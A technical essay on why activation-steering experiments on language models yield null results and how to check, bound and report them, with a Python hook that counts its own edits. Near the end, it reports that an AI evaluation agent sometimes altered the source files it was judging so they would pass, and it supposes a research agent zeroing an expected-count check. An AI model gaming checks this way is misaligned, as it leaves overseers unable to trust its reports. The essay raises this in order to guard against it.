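Suppose the checks show that αv reached the right tokens, and the refusal rate is still 40%. A broken hook no longer explains the result, but several other things could.

| Explanation | Observation that would identify it |
|---|---|
| The score was already at its floor or ceiling | The opposite push, or a finer measure such as token probability, shows an effect |
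| The judge or parser missed the change | A person reading pairs of replies sees a difference that the scores lack |
| The dose was too small | The behaviour changes at a larger dose that leaves unrelated tasks intact |
| The edit was at the wrong layer or tokens | The same kind of edit works elsewhere in the same model |
| Other pathways made up for the edit, or the model corrected it later | Editing several places together works where editing each alone does not, or an early effect fades |
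| The model does not use the direction | Other vectors work at the same site and dose, and removing the direction has no effect either |
| There were too few prompts | The confidence interval includes effects large enough to matter |

The scoring explanations come first because they are the cheapest to check.

### Floors, ceilings and judges

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, steered Qwen3-1.7B on factual questions. When the model doesn't know an answer, it either refuses or makes one up. Kazei trained a probe to tell the two apart and used the probe's direction as the steering vector. A hook added this vector to the last prompt token after the final layer, during prefill only. The typical activation there has a length of about 1,640, and the table gives doses as multiples of that length. Each group has 30 questions.

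| Reply without steering | Measure | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up answer | Opens like a refusal | 3% | 10% | 50% | 97% | 100% |
| Made-up answer | Judged a refusal | 0% | 0% | 13% | 30% | 30% |
| Refusal | Judged a refusal | 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last row contains a null caused by a ceiling. The model already refuses these questions, so pushing towards refusal changes nothing at any dose. Someone who tested only these questions and only positive doses would conclude that the direction has no effect. But pushing away from refusal at a modest dose lowers refusals to 40%, so the direction does have an effect.

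The first two rows describe the same replies, but the effect is about 90 percentage points by one measure and 30 by the other. Most of the steered replies open with something like "As of 2024" but still give a made-up answer. The right measure depends on whether the researcher cares about the first word or the whole reply.

Two measures of refusal can even move in opposite directions. Kazei ran a similar test on Llama 3.2 3B, with only 12 made-up answers. Without steering, all 12 opened like refusals, but the judge counted none as refusals because each went on to answer. At the largest negative dose, none used the usual refusal openings, but the judge counted 83% as refusals. A parser that searched for those openings would have shown refusals disappearing. Replies that a parser can't read cause a related problem, as in Walsh and Barkett's wager experiment.

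### How large a dose is enough?

Behaviour can stay the same over a wide range of steering strengths and then change abruptly. Kazei also steered with one sparse autoencoder feature on 30 questions with made-up answers, and checked whether the most probable first token began a refusal.

| Length of the edit | Relative to the activation | Questions that switched |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4% | 0 of 30 |
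| 200 | 12% | 0 of 30 |
| 400 | 24% | 11 of 30 |
| 750 | 46% | 30 of 30 |

A sweep that stopped at 200 would have given a perfect null for a vector that works on every question at 750. On a separate set of 201 questions, the same feature took effect more gradually, so the threshold also depends on the prompts. Zolfaghari's exact zeros, which disappeared when the dose changed, may have a similar explanation.

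Doses can also be too large to test a direction. The Llama sweep used edits up to about eight times the activation's length, and judged refusals rose to 83% at one end and 75% at the other. Similar effects from opposite pushes point to a general disturbance, as in Zolfaghari's Llama runs. Kazei notes that the sweep never included edits shorter than the activation and suggests repeating it at much smaller doses.

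One way to choose a dose is to measure how much the activation changes naturally between two conditions and give the edit the same length. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* tested this with function vectors, which are built from the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts that demonstrate a task. The tasks were changing verbs to the past tense in a Qwen model and translating English into Spanish in a Llama model. The steered prompts had their example answers shuffled, so they no longer demonstrated the task. The researchers tried to make each one produce the same answer as a correct version of the prompt.

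The reference intervention copied the final token's activation from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later one. This produced the target answer on all 64 test prompts in both models. The table gives the other effects as a share of the reference effect, measured by the log-probability margin between the target answer and the alternative.

| Edit at the final prompt token | Qwen | Llama |
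|---|---|---|
| Copy the correct activation at one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Add the function vector at the natural length | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Add the function vector at its usual length | 54% | 82% |

The usual vector was 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. A null at the natural length is therefore weak evidence that a vector can't steer the model. Success at 77 times that length shows that the vector can push the model, but it is weak evidence about what the model normally does. In Qwen, three other structured vectors of the same length, one of them built for a different task, had effects of 61% to 67%, at least as large as the intended vector's.

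### What a successful edit shows

Another edit in the same work supports a much stronger conclusion. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves through eight states and write down the state after each move. One part of the state is a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. In the main test, they gave the model the correct states up to a chosen point, then changed the layer-12 representation of the hidden bit at the token for its current value, leaving the text unchanged.

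If the model uses the edited bit, it should apply the next move to the new state. It did so on 80% of test items under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank. When the researchers kept the edit and changed the next move, the prediction changed to match, which would not happen if the edit merely favoured one answer. The edit also carried over to later states when the model wrote the states itself, though less reliably under the first set of rules.

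Function vectors have not passed a test of this kind, because translation has no known rule for updating an internal state. Their success shows that the model's output responds to the vector, but not that the vector recreates the state the model normally computes from. The two failed natural-scale edits suggest that it does not, at least at that layer and token.

### The wrong place, or only one of several

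Copying the correct activation at a single layer had almost no effect, even though it was what the model computes when it does the task. Copying the activations at all later layers as well worked every time. Later layers probably read the shuffled examples again from earlier tokens, which the one-layer edit did not change. The null result was real, but only for an edit at one layer and one token. To check for this explanation, a researcher can widen the edit step by step, to more layers or more tokens, and see where the behaviour starts to change.

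Information can also take several routes through the same layers. In the hidden-bit experiment, the researchers searched for the connections that carry the edited bit to the next prediction. Under one set of rules, disabling a single attention connection removed 94% of the edit's effect. Under the other, disabling any single component removed at most 24%, but disabling four connections together removed about 69%. Someone who tested components one at a time in the second case would have found only small effects and, with few test items, might have reported several of them as nulls.

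#### When the model recovers from the edit

A model can also recover from a delivered edit while it is writing. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered five models with features unrelated to the question. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability and steered it towards body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", and then gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability. The hook kept adding the vector to every generated token, and a stray reference to optics in the second attempt suggests the steering still had some effect.

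A judge model scored each attempt from 0 to 100. Unsteered replies averaged about 90, and the researchers set each feature's strength so that first attempts would average 30. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered replies, and in 3.8% the last attempt was better than the first. The four smaller models recovered in fewer than 1% of replies. Without steering, none of 7,892 replies contained a restart.

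This kind of recovery would make steering look weaker to anyone who scored only the end of a reply. Scoring the beginning and end separately would reveal it. But it is too rare to explain a complete null, because even if every recovered reply had gone from 0 to 100, the average final score would have risen by only 3.8 points. However, McKenzie and colleagues counted only explicit restarts, so silent recovery could be more common.

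The model can restart without detecting the edit, because the off-topic text is enough to prompt a restart. When the researchers gave an unsteered copy the off-topic opening and let it continue, it restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases and improved in about 95% of those. In the matching steered runs, the model restarted in 2% to 3% of cases and improved in about half of those, so continued steering makes the recovery worse.

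The recovery after the restart is harder to explain. On a separate relevance score, steered text scored 8.7 with no on-topic opening and 30.4 when it followed one, while the model's own text after a restart scored 54.5. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that on-topic context explains roughly half of the recovery. But the comparison may favour the model's own text, because they took it from replies in which the later attempt had already scored better.

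### A direction that the model does not use

The model may contain the information but not use this direction for the behaviour, which is often the explanation that interests the researcher most. She supports it mainly by ruling out the alternatives, but one test gives more direct evidence. She can add αv at layer 12 and subtract it just before the last layer. If the activations then nearly match those of an unsteered run, the layers in between hardly responded to the vector.

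A null result applies only to the direction tested, and other directions can carry the same information. Kazei trained the refusal probe twice, once on activations before the model's last normalization step and once on activations after it. The two probes had similar accuracy (88.9% and 89.4%), but the cosine between their directions was only 0.49. When Kazei steered with each at 0.9 times the activation's length, one turned 41% of first tokens into refusal openings and the other 92%. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how well its direction will steer.

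The vector may also be a poor summary of the concept. Braun compared steering on 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable where the activation differences between paired prompts pointed in similar directions. If the differences point in many directions, their average may represent none of them well, and a null is stronger evidence against the vector than against the concept. Researchers can measure this agreement before steering.

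#### Kazei's correctness direction

Kazei also reports a null. A second probe, at layer 18, predicted whether the model's answer would be correct. Kazei added the probe's direction to the last prompt token at six doses between −3,000 and +3,000, on 30 questions the model had answered correctly and 30 it had answered wrongly. At both extremes, 17% of the wrong answers became correct, and 80% to 83% of the correct answers stayed correct. Refusals varied between 0% and 17% with no clear relation to dose.

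The edit in Kazei's experiment took effect. Kazei always picked the most probable token, so the answers should have stayed the same without an effective edit, but one question switched to a correct answer at all six doses. The experiment showed no effect of direction. Ten of the 30 wrong answers became correct at some dose, and five questions accounted for most of the switches. Kazei found that the model had nearly got these five right already, so a push in either direction could change the answer.

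The refusal experiment is a positive control for much of the set-up, including the one-time edit, the judge and the number of questions. It does not control for the layer, because the refusal vector was added after the last layer and the correctness vector at layer 18. Refusal is also easier to produce. The model can always open with a refusal, but it can give the right answer only if it has the fact, and no fixed vector can supply a different missing fact for each question. Kazei gives this as the reason that only the refusal vector changed behaviour.

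The evidence that the model represents correctness at all is weak here. The probe's accuracy was 82.4%, against 80.0% for a classifier given only features of the question, including how hard Kazei had expected it to be. The direction may therefore have contained little information about correctness.

### Seven models and no corrected answers

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) report a more complete null in *Detection Without Correction*. They tested two GPT-2 models, four Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B, ranging from 117 million to 7 billion parameters, on 500 trivia questions. For each model, they computed a direction separating correct from false answers and added it to the last prompt token, at the layer where their probe worked best. They tried doses of 1, 2 and 3 standard deviations in both directions. Steering did not correct a single false answer in any of the 42 combinations of model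 and dose. It also corrected none when they steered at the final layer or when they sampled tokens at random.

They took care with the hooks that recorded activations. They avoided placing the model on the GPU automatically because, they write, this causes silent hook failures. They also checked their code for a bug that would have returned zeros for the largest Pythia model. They report no comparable check for the steering runs. They don't give the size of the edit in the edited tensor, the number of replies that changed, or results for a vector known to work. These omissions aren't evidence that the steering failed to arrive, since researchers often run checks they don't write up.

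Even if every edit arrived, the zero has several possible explanations:

- **The measure.** A correction required an exact match with the right answer. GPT-2 Small answers only 13% of the questions correctly, so it probably lacks most of the facts that it would need. The probability of the right answer would be a finer measure. So would testing whether the opposite push makes correct answers false.
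- **The dose.** Roy and colleagues don't give the length of their edits relative to the activations. Three standard deviations may be close to natural variation, where the function vectors did almost nothing.
- **The site.** They edited one token at one layer. At the final layer, such an edit can directly change only the first token of the answer, because no later layer reads it.
- **The direction.** A probe's AUC is the chance that it ranks a random false answer above a random correct one, so 0.5 is guessing. The best values ranged from 0.58 to 0.73. Roy and colleagues write that models below 400 million parameters have no reliable signal, so steering failures in those models are not examples of detection without correction.

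A result of exactly zero is surprising because resampling usually turns a few wrong answers into right ones, as did steering in either direction in Kazei's experiment. Counting the replies that changed would help explain it.

Roy and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether the direction plays no causal part or the intervention was poorly calibrated. They also limit the null to steering at one layer and one position. But they describe the signal as "not a causal control point" under this kind of intervention, which is too strong when poor calibration could also explain the null.

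### What a null can claim

A sound null claim includes the vector, the layer, the tokens, the range of doses, the measure, the model, the prompts and a bound on the effect. For the running example, it might read: "Adding this difference-of-means vector at layer 12, at every token, with lengths of 25%, 50% and 100% of the median activation length, changed this model's refusal rate on these prompts by less than 5 percentage points."

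Naming the model matters when reporting a null result, because steering results often don't carry over to other models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three steering methods that earlier studies had tried on only a few models. One of them, DoLa, compares a model's predictions at early and late layers to favour factual answers. On a test of truthfulness, it raised the accuracy of the first 7B Llama model from 26% to 32%, but left Llama 3 8B at 32% and lowered Qwen 2 72B from 44% to 39%.

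#### Testing for a small effect

The bound on the effect's size has to come from the data. An ordinary significance test checks only whether the data rule out an effect of zero, and a small experiment may not rule out zero even when the effect is large. Equivalence testing checks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter.

The researcher first chooses a margin Δ, the smallest change that she would care about, before looking at the results. Let d be the true change in the refusal rate. She then runs two one-sided tests:

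1. The first tries to reject the hypothesis that d ≤ −Δ.
2. The second tries to reject the hypothesis that d ≥ Δ.

If both one-sided tests reject at the 5% level, the researcher can claim that the change, d, lies between −Δ and Δ. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for d fits inside those limits.

Suppose Δ is 5 percentage points, and 40% of replies are refusals both with and without steering. With 400 separate prompts in each condition, the standard error is

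√(0.4 × 0.6/400 + 0.4 × 0.6/400) ≈ 0.035

The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors either side of zero, from −5.7 to +5.7 points. It doesn't fit inside the margin, so the experiment can't support the claim even though the two rates are identical. If the true change were zero, she would need about 2,080 prompts per condition for a 90% chance of getting an interval that fits.

Using the same 400 prompts in both conditions can make the interval much narrower. Suppose steering turns 12 refusals into answers and 12 answers into refusals. The standard error is then √24/400, or about 0.012, and the interval is −2.0 to +2.0 points, which is narrow enough to support the claim.

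| 90% interval, in points | Conclusion with a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|
| −2 to +2 | Any effect is smaller than the margin |
| −6 to +6 | Inconclusive |
| +1 to +4 | There is probably an effect, but it is smaller than the margin |
| +6 to +14 | There is an effect larger than the margin |

To make the claim for every dose she tested, she needs every dose to pass. She doesn't need to correct for the number of tests, because if the claim is false, at least one dose has a large effect, and that dose has at most a 5% chance of passing.

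Similar rates in small samples do not establish that the true rates are equal. When Kazei forced 30 unsteered replies to begin with "As", 37% became refusals, compared with 30% under the refusal vector. If the two sets are treated as independent, the 90% interval for the difference is roughly −13 to +27 points, so Kazei is right to warn that the comparison is not powered as an equivalence test. The same applies to the correctness direction, where the rate was 17% at each extreme but the true rates could differ by about 16 points either way.

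If an event has probability p, the chance of never seeing it in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after a count of zero, 3/n is an approximate upper bound on p with 95% confidence. Qwen2.5-7B got about 180 of the 500 trivia questions wrong, but Roy and colleagues don't state how many of those they steered. Zero corrections at a given dose would put the true rate below about 1.7% if they steered all of them, but only below about 10% if they steered 30.

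Individual replies can change even when the average stays within the margin. With 4,000 prompts, steering could turn 1,000 refusals into answers and 1,000 answers into refusals. The average would not change, and its interval would be only −1.8 to +1.8 points. This is a realistic worry because Braun describes steering effects that help on some prompts and backfire on others. The researcher should also report how many replies switched and compare that with the number that switch between two unsteered runs.

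### Can one always ask for another layer or dose?

A critic can object to any null result by asking for a test at another layer, with a larger dose or on different tokens. The evidence partly supports this objection. Kazei's feature had no effect on 30 questions at a length of 200 but worked on all of them at 750. Copying an activation failed at one layer but succeeded when the researchers continued copying through the later layers. No finite set of experiments can show that a model never uses some piece of information.

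But a researcher can settle a narrower question if she sets the limits of the search in advance. She might include every layer where the probe beats a classifier that sees only the prompt, and raise the dose until random vectors of the same length start to damage performance on unrelated tasks. She would also fix the tokens, the measure and the equivalence margin. If every combination passes the equivalence test, she can stop searching for that claim. Someone who then proposes another layer is proposing a new hypothesis and should explain why the effect would appear there.

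A researcher who wants a null can abuse fixed dose limits by choosing a narrow range of weak doses. A positive control helps guard against this, because if vectors known to work have no effect in that range, the range is poorly suited to testing a new one.

Searching more settings also raises the chance of a false positive. With 80 layers, 5 doses and 3 choices of tokens, there are 1,200 combinations. If the vector has no effect in any of them, about 60 will still pass a test at the 5% level on average. The best combination therefore has to be confirmed on new prompts. The function-vector researchers did this by choosing the layer and strength on one set of prompts and testing on another.

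Steering can fail even after a broad search over settings. Da Silva and colleagues tested function vectors and a related method on up to 36 models, applying the vector at each layer in turn. For function vectors, they also varied the number of attention heads used to build the vector. Performance still varied widely, and many models showed no improvement. A poor choice of single layer therefore doesn't explain the failures in those models.

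## How can software and reporting make failed interventions visible?

All the checks described so far depend on a researcher remembering to run them. Software can automate some of them by stopping with an error when an intervention can't take effect. Papers can also report enough detail for readers to judge whether the intervention was applied.

### What current libraries do

TransformerLens builds models with named hook points. According to its *The Hook System*, a hook point is a module that passes its input through unchanged, so a user can attach a hook by name, such as `blocks.5.attn.hook_z`. The library has two model classes, the older `HookedTransformer` and the newer `TransformerBridge`.

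nnsight works differently. The user writes an edit as an ordinary assignment inside a `with` block, and the library uses PyTorch hooks to apply it during the run.

| What goes wrong | TransformerLens | nnsight |
|---|---|---|
| A name matches nothing | Probably an error for a misspelled string, but silent for a filter function that rejects every name | Python should raise an error, because the user refers to the module directly |
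| The configuration switches off the hook point | An error in `HookedTransformer` if the hook goes through the model's check; no documented error in `TransformerBridge` | Does not apply, because nnsight uses the model's own modules |
| The run never reaches the module | Silent | The user's code waits for a value that never comes; the package description does not give the outcome |

The first row relies partly on inference. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedRootModule module* describes choosing hook points with a string or with a function that returns true or false for each name, but not what happens if nothing matches. The model stores its modules in a dictionary, so looking up a misspelled string should raise a `KeyError`. If a function returns false for every name, there is nothing to look up, so that error should not occur.

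A hook filter could easily stop matching anything when a researcher moves a script from `HookedTransformer` to `TransformerBridge`. In `HookedTransformer`, the function `lambda name: name.endswith("hook_resid_post")` selects the residual stream after every layer. In `TransformerBridge`, the corresponding name for layer 5 is `blocks.5.hook_out`, and the old names work only in a compatibility mode. Without that mode, the function would probably select nothing.

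The best safeguard in TransformerLens covers hook points that are off by default, such as `attn.hook_result`, which gives the separate output of each attention head. The source code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026) raises an error if a user adds a hook there without turning on the matching setting, and does the same for several hook points on the inputs to attention and the MLP. However, the check is in the model's code, and adding a hook directly to a hook point, as the documentation also shows, appears to skip it. The check is also an `assert` statement, which Python ignores when run with the `-O` option.

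In `TransformerBridge`, these hook points always exist but receive activations only when the setting is on. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.benchmarks.hook_registration module* describes a test that enables each setting in turn and confirms that at least one layer's hook captures something. That test would find a fault in the library, but it doesn't detect when a user forgets to turn the setting on.

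TransformerLens uses PyTorch's forward hooks, so it too gives no warning when a hooked module never runs. For example, `HookedTransformer` can start a run partway through the stack from a saved residual stream. If the run starts at layer 13, a hook on layer 12 never fires, and the model still returns ordinary logits.

#### Waiting for a value

In nnsight, code that reads a module's output waits until the model reaches that module. NDIF's package description for version 0.6.2, *nnsight*, lists an `OutOfOrderError` for code that accesses modules in the wrong order. A researcher who tries to edit layer 2 after reading layer 5 therefore gets an error.

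The same description warns that code placed after an unbounded loop over generation steps never runs. If she records logits in such a loop and puts her steering edit below it, the reply will be unsteered. The description mentions a `NameError` in this situation, but Python raises that error only if later code uses a variable defined in the skipped lines. Her edit doesn't define one, so skipping it raises no error.

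nnsight also offers a partial answer to the question in the forum thread *Pytorch Transformer doesn't work with register_forward_pre_hook*, whose poster wanted a systematic way to find modules that the model never calls. Printing a module's `.source` lists the operations in its `forward()` method. If a child module is missing from the list, the parent may be using its weights without calling it.

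Even with a good library, old code can break when a layer's return type changes. In the description of version 0.6.2 of NDIF's *nnsight*, GPT-2 layers return a tuple, which is edited with `output[0][:] = 0`. In the description of version 0.8.4, a GPT-2 layer returns a plain tensor, and the edit is made to `output[:]` instead. With the newer behaviour, the old line would zero only the first prompt in a batch. Another old line, `output[0][:, -1, :] = 0`, would crash because it uses three indices on `output[0]`, which now has two dimensions.

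A researcher who uses the intervention library pyvene, or any other tool, can test her version with three deliberate mistakes: misspelling a name, hooking something that the configuration has switched off, and hooking a module that the run skips. If the script finishes normally in any of these cases, she needs to add her own check.

### A hook that checks its own count

One such check requires the researcher to predict how many tokens the hook will edit, and stops the script if the count is different:

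```python
@contextmanager
def steering(layer, v, alpha, expected):
    edits = 0
    def steer(module, args, output):
        nonlocal edits
        new = output + alpha * v
        edits += int((new != output).any(dim=-1).sum())
        return new
    handle = layer.register_forward_hook(steer)
    try:
        yield
    finally:
        handle.remove()
    if edits != expected:
        raise RuntimeError(f"predicted {expected} edits, counted {edits}")
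```

`contextmanager`, from Python's `contextlib`, lets the function work in a `with` statement. The code before `yield` runs when the block starts, and the code after it runs when the block ends. The hook compares the activations before and after the addition and counts the tokens where at least one coordinate changed, so it doesn't count a token whose whole edit disappears in rounding.

For a 200-token prompt and a 50-token reply with the KV cache on, the prediction is 200 + 49 = 249:

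```python
with steering(layer, v, alpha, expected=249):
    reply = model.generate(**prompt, min_new_tokens=50, max_new_tokens=50)
```

If the hook is on another copy of the model, the count is 0 and the script stops. The count is also 0 if the block contains a generator that produces its replies only after the block ends. With the KV cache off, the count is 11,225, because every pass processes the whole text again. If the software reuses cached keys and values for 192 prompt tokens, the count is 57.

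PyTorch's own tests of hooks work in a similar way. In Android's copy, *test module hooks*, a hook adds its number to a list called `fired_hooks` and checks that it is running on the expected module. nodrill's *Find out why the context is missing* describes a related check in a Python package that makes values available inside a block of code. In a debugging mode, the package warns if the block ends and nothing has read the value. A warning makes sense there because an unused value is often harmless, but an error is better for steering because a warning is easy to miss among thousands of lines of output.

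#### Costs and gaps

The researcher has to know the length of the reply to predict the count. If replies can end early, she can calculate the prediction from the finished text. In a padded batch, the count includes padding tokens, so the prediction has to include them too. The error appears only at the end of the block, which could be hours into a run, so it's worth trying the script on two prompts first.

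The call to `int()` makes the CPU wait for the GPU every time the hook runs, which slows generation and makes CUDA graph capture fail. Both problems go away if `edits` is a GPU tensor that the hook updates with `edits.add_(...)` and the script reads once at the end. A CUDA graph that includes this addition repeats it on every replay, so the count still increases each time. She should set the counter to zero after the warm-up run.

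The check still misses several faults. It counts edits inside the hook, so the count is still 249 if someone deletes `return new`. Counting edits at the next layer's input would catch this, but the script would need a saved copy of the clean activations for comparison. The check also passes if the hook edits the wrong tokens but the expected number of them, or uses the wrong layer or vector. Two nested `with` blocks would double the dose, and each would still count 249. The predicted count may also rest on the same mistake as the hook.

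### Evaluating research by running its code

Someone other than the original researcher can also look for faults. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, a set of AI agents that evaluate interpretability research by reading its code and data and rerunning the experiments. They tested it on 30 research outputs: ten AI-agent replications of published work, ten AI-agent answers to open-ended questions, and ten repositories written by people.

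MechEvalAgent uses lists of yes/no checks. On average, checks of execution quality failed 60% of the time and checks of consistency failed 27.3% of the time. The consistency check for whether the code follows the plan failed for 23.3% of outputs, which would be 7 of the 30.

These figures don't measure dead hooks. Many of the execution failures came from missing packages or tensors of the wrong shape, and the research agents often fixed such errors a few steps later. The checks also cover redundant code, which may not affect the result. MechEvalAgent evaluated each output three times and counted a check as failed if it failed in any of them. If a check wrongly fails 5% of the time, independently in each run, this rule raises the rate of false failures to about 14%.

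A hook that silently fails could pass many of these checks, because rerunning the code gives the same null result. An independent replication with new hook code is more likely to expose the fault, unless the new code has the same fault.

MechEvalAgent's evaluations agreed with human experts more than 80% of the time. It found 67 of the 87 failures that the experts identified, and 51 more they had missed. When Bai and colleagues removed its access to the code or its ability to run the code, agreement fell to about 45%. This is good evidence that running the code helps, but the experts were three of the paper's authors, and only one of them judged each output.

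Some of the faults resemble a failed intervention. In one AI-written project, the report said the evidence "strongly supports" its claim about a circuit, a set of components thought to carry out a task, even though the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. In another, removing the proposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. Comparing the conclusion with the numbers was enough to find both problems. Finding a dead hook takes a deliberate check, because its numbers are consistent with the conclusion that the intervention had no effect.

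### When AI agents run the experiments

AI agents make silent failures a bigger concern, partly because of how they debug. When their code crashes, they read the error and change the code until it runs. Bai and colleagues describe research agents that hit a shape error, inspected the tensors and fixed it. Debugging this way removes faults that raise errors but leaves the silent ones, because nothing prompts the agent to look for them.

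An agent can also write code that turns a visible error into a silent one. One project in the study contained code that switched to GPT-2 Medium if the intended model failed to load. The experiment then continued with that model. In a steering script, the equivalent would be a hook that catches its own errors and returns the original activations. A person might write the same code but is more likely to watch the run and notice something odd.

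An agent can also write one faulty steering function and quickly use it in 200 experiments. All 200 can then give null results for the same reason, so their agreement adds very little evidence.

Automatic checks suit agents because an error gives the agent something to act on. But the agent may clear the error without fixing its cause. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes changed the source files it was evaluating to justify a pass, despite instructions not to. A research agent could likewise change `expected` from 249 to 0. Code that the agent can't edit should therefore compute the expected value from the lengths of the prompt and the reply.

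Better documentation may prevent some faults. NDIF publishes instruction files that give coding agents current information about nnsight, which should help if an agent would otherwise write code based on how layers behaved in an older version.

### A reporting standard for steering nulls

A paper that reports a steering null can fit the necessary information into a short table. The entries here are invented, and follow the running example:

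| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Library versions | PyTorch 2.9.1, Transformers 4.57.1 |
| Execution mode | Eager, bfloat16, KV cache on, prefix caching off, batches of 16 |
| Hook site | Output of `model.layers.12`, a single tensor containing the full residual stream |
| Tokens edited | Every prompt and reply token except padding |
| Dose | 25%, 50% and 100% of the median activation length at this site |
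| Delivery evidence | At the input to layer 13, the measured edit was 0.99 to 1.01 times the intended one at every edited token |
| Positive control | A known refusal vector at the same site and doses raised refusals from 40% to 60% |
| Bound on the effect | 90% interval from −2 to +2 percentage points at every dose, with a margin of 5 points set in advance |

The first five items take almost no effort to record, since a script can write them to a file during the run. Other people can also use them to look for faults the researcher didn't know about.

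There are reasonable arguments against making all eight compulsory. A researcher may have no vector known to work at her intervention site, and building one could take longer than the original experiment. An inference engine may let her compare logits but not record activations. Someone who tries 40 layers in an exploratory study can't be expected to run a full control at each one.

Compulsory items would also make null results harder to publish than positive ones. Researchers already have reasons to leave null results unpublished, and eight more requirements would give them another. The published record could get worse even if individual papers improved.

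Authors can also satisfy a checklist without showing that the intervention reached the model. Bai and colleagues warn that yes/no checks are brittle when the evidence is mixed, because they force a definite answer in borderline cases. An author whose hook was called 600 times could tick "delivery evidence" even if the hook never returned its edit to the model. Reporting the call count is more useful to readers than reporting only the tick.

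A better rule is to require an entry for every item, accept "not done" as an entry, and limit the claim to what the entries support. Without a positive control or a bound, the author can still report that she delivered this edit and saw no change on these prompts. If the delivery evidence is missing, she can report only that she ran a steering script and the score stayed the same.
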